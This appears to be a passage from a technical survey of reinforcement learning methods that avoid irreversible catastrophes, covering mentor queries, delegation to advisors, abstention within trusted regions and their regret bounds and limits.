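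The weights make wrong actions rare, and the similarity check limits the risk from each one. For example, with L = 1, a hundred wrong actions within 0.0001 of relevant advice add at most 1% to the risk over the whole run. Both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question go to zero as T grows. If one number describes each situation, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^(5/6). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 questions in a million rounds.

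### Earning reward as well as surviving

A delivery robot could survive by never leaving the depot, but it would deliver nothing. In their later paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to Markov decision processes with traps and also require the learner to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor would from the same starting state.

The proof considers what the mentor would earn if placed in the learner's states. The learner can earn less than the mentor by taking worse actions than the mentor would in those states, or by ending up in worse states. The earlier guarantee directly limits the harm from worse actions.

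The proof limits the harm from worse states by using the fact that the learner never sees payoffs. The guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, and "catastrophe" can mean ending up in any chosen set of states. This limits how far the learner's probability of being in those states can differ from the mentor's. If the difference is at most 1 percentage point at every step and the learner can earn at most 1 point per step, it loses at most 100 points over 10,000 steps from being in worse states.

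The resulting bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table sets all constants to 1.

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Steps before questions fall to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 316,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

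The bound weakens because the learner needs advice close to every state it might meet, and the number of answers required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Nesterov's count of trials does. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for problems where every error is recoverable, has the same exponent, so the traps do not cause this growth. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions, and acknowledge that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

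### Doing better than the mentor

Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, and they designed an agent called Mentee in response. Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor but makes its own plans, so it can do better than the mentor, unlike a learner that only copies.

Mentee starts with one prior over computable environments and another over policies the mentor might have. At each step, it estimates how much its beliefs would change, measured by KL divergence, if the mentor took over for a while. The probability that it hands control to the mentor is proportional to this expected *information gain*, up to a cap. The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

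Both priors have finite entropy, so Mentee has a finite amount to learn. If 100 bits remain and each period with the mentor yields at least one bit on average, Mentee can expect at most 100 such periods. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that Mentee hands control to the mentor goes to zero, and that the value of Mentee's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proof assumes that the prior includes the mentor's true policy.

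In the grid of traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than the mentor while handing control to it on only 6.7% of steps, averaged over 20 runs. Once Mentee had found a source of reward, it could return there, while the mentor wandered off. The test suited Mentee because the mentor never made a fatal mistake and Mentee's prior included policies of the mentor's kind.

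Mentee explores safely, but a wrong belief can still lead it into a trap when it acts on its own plans. The guarantee would then mean little, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who starts from the same trap.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* gives a stronger guarantee for a smaller class of problems. Kosoy compares the learner with the best policy from the starting state, so falling into a trap counts against it. The guarantee requires finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and each hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor, which Kosoy calls an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and in every state it must have a probability above some ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

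An advisor can meet these conditions and still perform badly. If there are ten harmless options and one is the best, an advisor who picks among them at random qualifies for any ε below 0.1. A learner that always delegated to this advisor would lose reward at a constant rate, but Kosoy's learner approaches the best possible average reward.

The learner regularly samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action in that state under every hypothesis the learner still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise the learner lets the advisor act and updates its beliefs from what the advisor does. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable.

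Regret grows at most as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most as H^(1/4), where H = 1/(1−γ) is the number of steps that matter to the learner. However, the regret bound also grows quickly with the number of hypotheses, so it is informative only for very long horizons. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, H must be above about 46 million steps.

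### Declining to act

A learner without a mentor might learn from bad experiences it survives. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a person who becomes more careful about food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut develop a method that works similarly.

In each round, the learner sees an input and either *commits*, following a policy it already has, or *abstains*. Abstaining always earns 0 and reveals nothing. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs and is positive at one familiar input, the origin. Distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. Regret compares the learner with the better of the two choices in every round.

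A learner that commits on the first round regardless of the input can have infinite expected regret. Suppose committing at distance d earns 1 − Ld, and the input is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected distance, so the expected distance is infinite. Abstaining would have earned 0, so committing at distance d causes regret of at least Ld − 1. The expected regret in the first round is therefore also infinite, and later rounds can't reduce it because regret in a round is never negative.

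The same argument applies to a learner that commits on the first round with any fixed positive probability. Standard bandit methods are vulnerable because they begin by trying every option.

No learner, however cautious, can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, when inputs can be arbitrarily far from the origin. Suppose every input is at distance T. Committing might earn 1 at every distance, or it might earn 1 − Ld at distance d. Both possibilities satisfy the assumptions, and, as in the Heaven or Hell problem, the learner can distinguish them only by committing. If it never commits, it loses T in the good case, and if it commits even once, it loses LT − 1 in the bad case.

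### Learning inside a trusted region

A learner can succeed between these extremes when enough inputs are close to familiar ones. Liaw and Plaut draw a *trusted region* of radius ln T around the origin. Their learner always abstains outside this region. Inside, it divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until evidence shows that committing there is harmful.

With one dimension, L = 1 and a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8 and there are roughly 2,800 cells of width 0.01. A single commitment can lose at most about 14 points, which the learner can tolerate over a million rounds. For each cell, the learner takes the average reward so far and adds a margin for noise and for variation within the cell. If the total is negative, it never commits there again.

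When inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, regret provably grows more slowly than T. Ignoring constants, the bound is the sum of two terms. The first is T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (log T)^(n+1), which again worsens with more dimensions. The second is the expected number of inputs outside the region, where the learner may miss good opportunities. Even in one dimension, the bound improves on always abstaining only after about 25 million rounds.

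The method did well much sooner in simulations, which ran for up to 500,000 rounds with one-dimensional inputs. Liaw and Plaut compared it with always committing, always abstaining, and a standard bandit method called Lipschitz UCB1. When committing earned 1 for every input, both learning methods did well. When it earned 1 − |x|, the result depended on how often extreme inputs occurred. UCB1 still did well with normally distributed inputs because extreme ones were so rare.

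With inputs from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often, UCB1 had very large regret. The trusted-region method learned where to commit without risking a catastrophic loss. At 500,000 rounds, about 5% of Cauchy inputs fall outside the trusted region. If committing had earned 1 point on every input, abstaining on those outside the region would have given up about 24,000 points. Liaw and Plaut present the simulations as illustrations, and they found no other risk-sensitive method that would allow a fair comparison.

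### Can the learner trust its mentor?

A learner that matches its mentor is only as safe as the mentor. If the mentor's small risks add up to an almost certain catastrophe, a learner that does equally well has no regret but is also almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

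Kosoy's method is especially sensitive to rare slips by the advisor because it treats an action as safe if the advisor would ever take it. If the advisor takes a fatal shortcut once in a thousand visits, the method allows the learner to take it every time.

Bad advice can also be worse than none. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tests learners that start with data from unreliable experts. When the expert mostly picked wrong actions at random, its data gave the learner little or no benefit. When the expert mostly acted as if it were in a different world, the learner came to believe it was in that world and had more regret than a learner with no expert.

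A mentor may also act safely without being able to recognise danger. Cohen and colleagues note that people may never take some dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. Such a mentor could safely demonstrate what to do but might fail to veto a fatal plan. If the mentor can recognise risky actions as they arise, Cohen and colleagues think a veto is better than Mentee because it interferes less with the learner.

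### Is the mentor available?

Liaw and Plaut doubt that every AI system can have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows. Experiments suggest that some learners need much less help than the worst-case bounds imply. In *When to Ask for Help*, a simulated robot learns to predict when it is stuck and calls a person to reset it. It needed 80 resets on one object-handling task and 124 on another, roughly one every 25,000 steps.

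At each reset, the person also labels which of the recent states were reversible. Every state after the first irreversible one is irreversible too, so the person can find the first one by binary search, which takes about ten labels for 1,000 steps. In a simulated maze, 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states.

This robot asks for help after the mistake, so the method works only for damage that a person can repair. The robot may also wrongly judge that it isn't stuck, which delays its request for help. A mentor who prevents mistakes has to answer before the learner acts, and there may not be time for that when a car is about to crash.

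### Can the learner measure similarity?

The learner also has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure of similarity based on size alone would wrongly treat them as alike. Their learner doesn't need to know L or how to describe a situation in numbers, but it does need exact distances to earlier situations. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

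The trusted-region method also needs L and the noise level. Its radius depends only on T, so the possible loss grows with L. If L were 100 instead of 1 in the million-round example, one commitment near the edge could lose nearly 1,400 points instead of 14. The guarantee also assumes the distribution of inputs stays the same, so it doesn't cover a machine whose surroundings gradually change.

### Is doing nothing safe?

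A web service can often decline a request without harm, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient. A car that stops in the fast lane may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent. In these cases, abstaining has consequences of its own, so its reward is not always 0.

Engineers can replace "do nothing" with a fallback, such as steering the car to the side of the road. The fallback has to be safe from every state in which the learner might need it, including states it reached by committing to an action a moment earlier. That requires the same kind of prior knowledge as SOOPER's conservative policy, and someone has to supply that knowledge before the learner starts.
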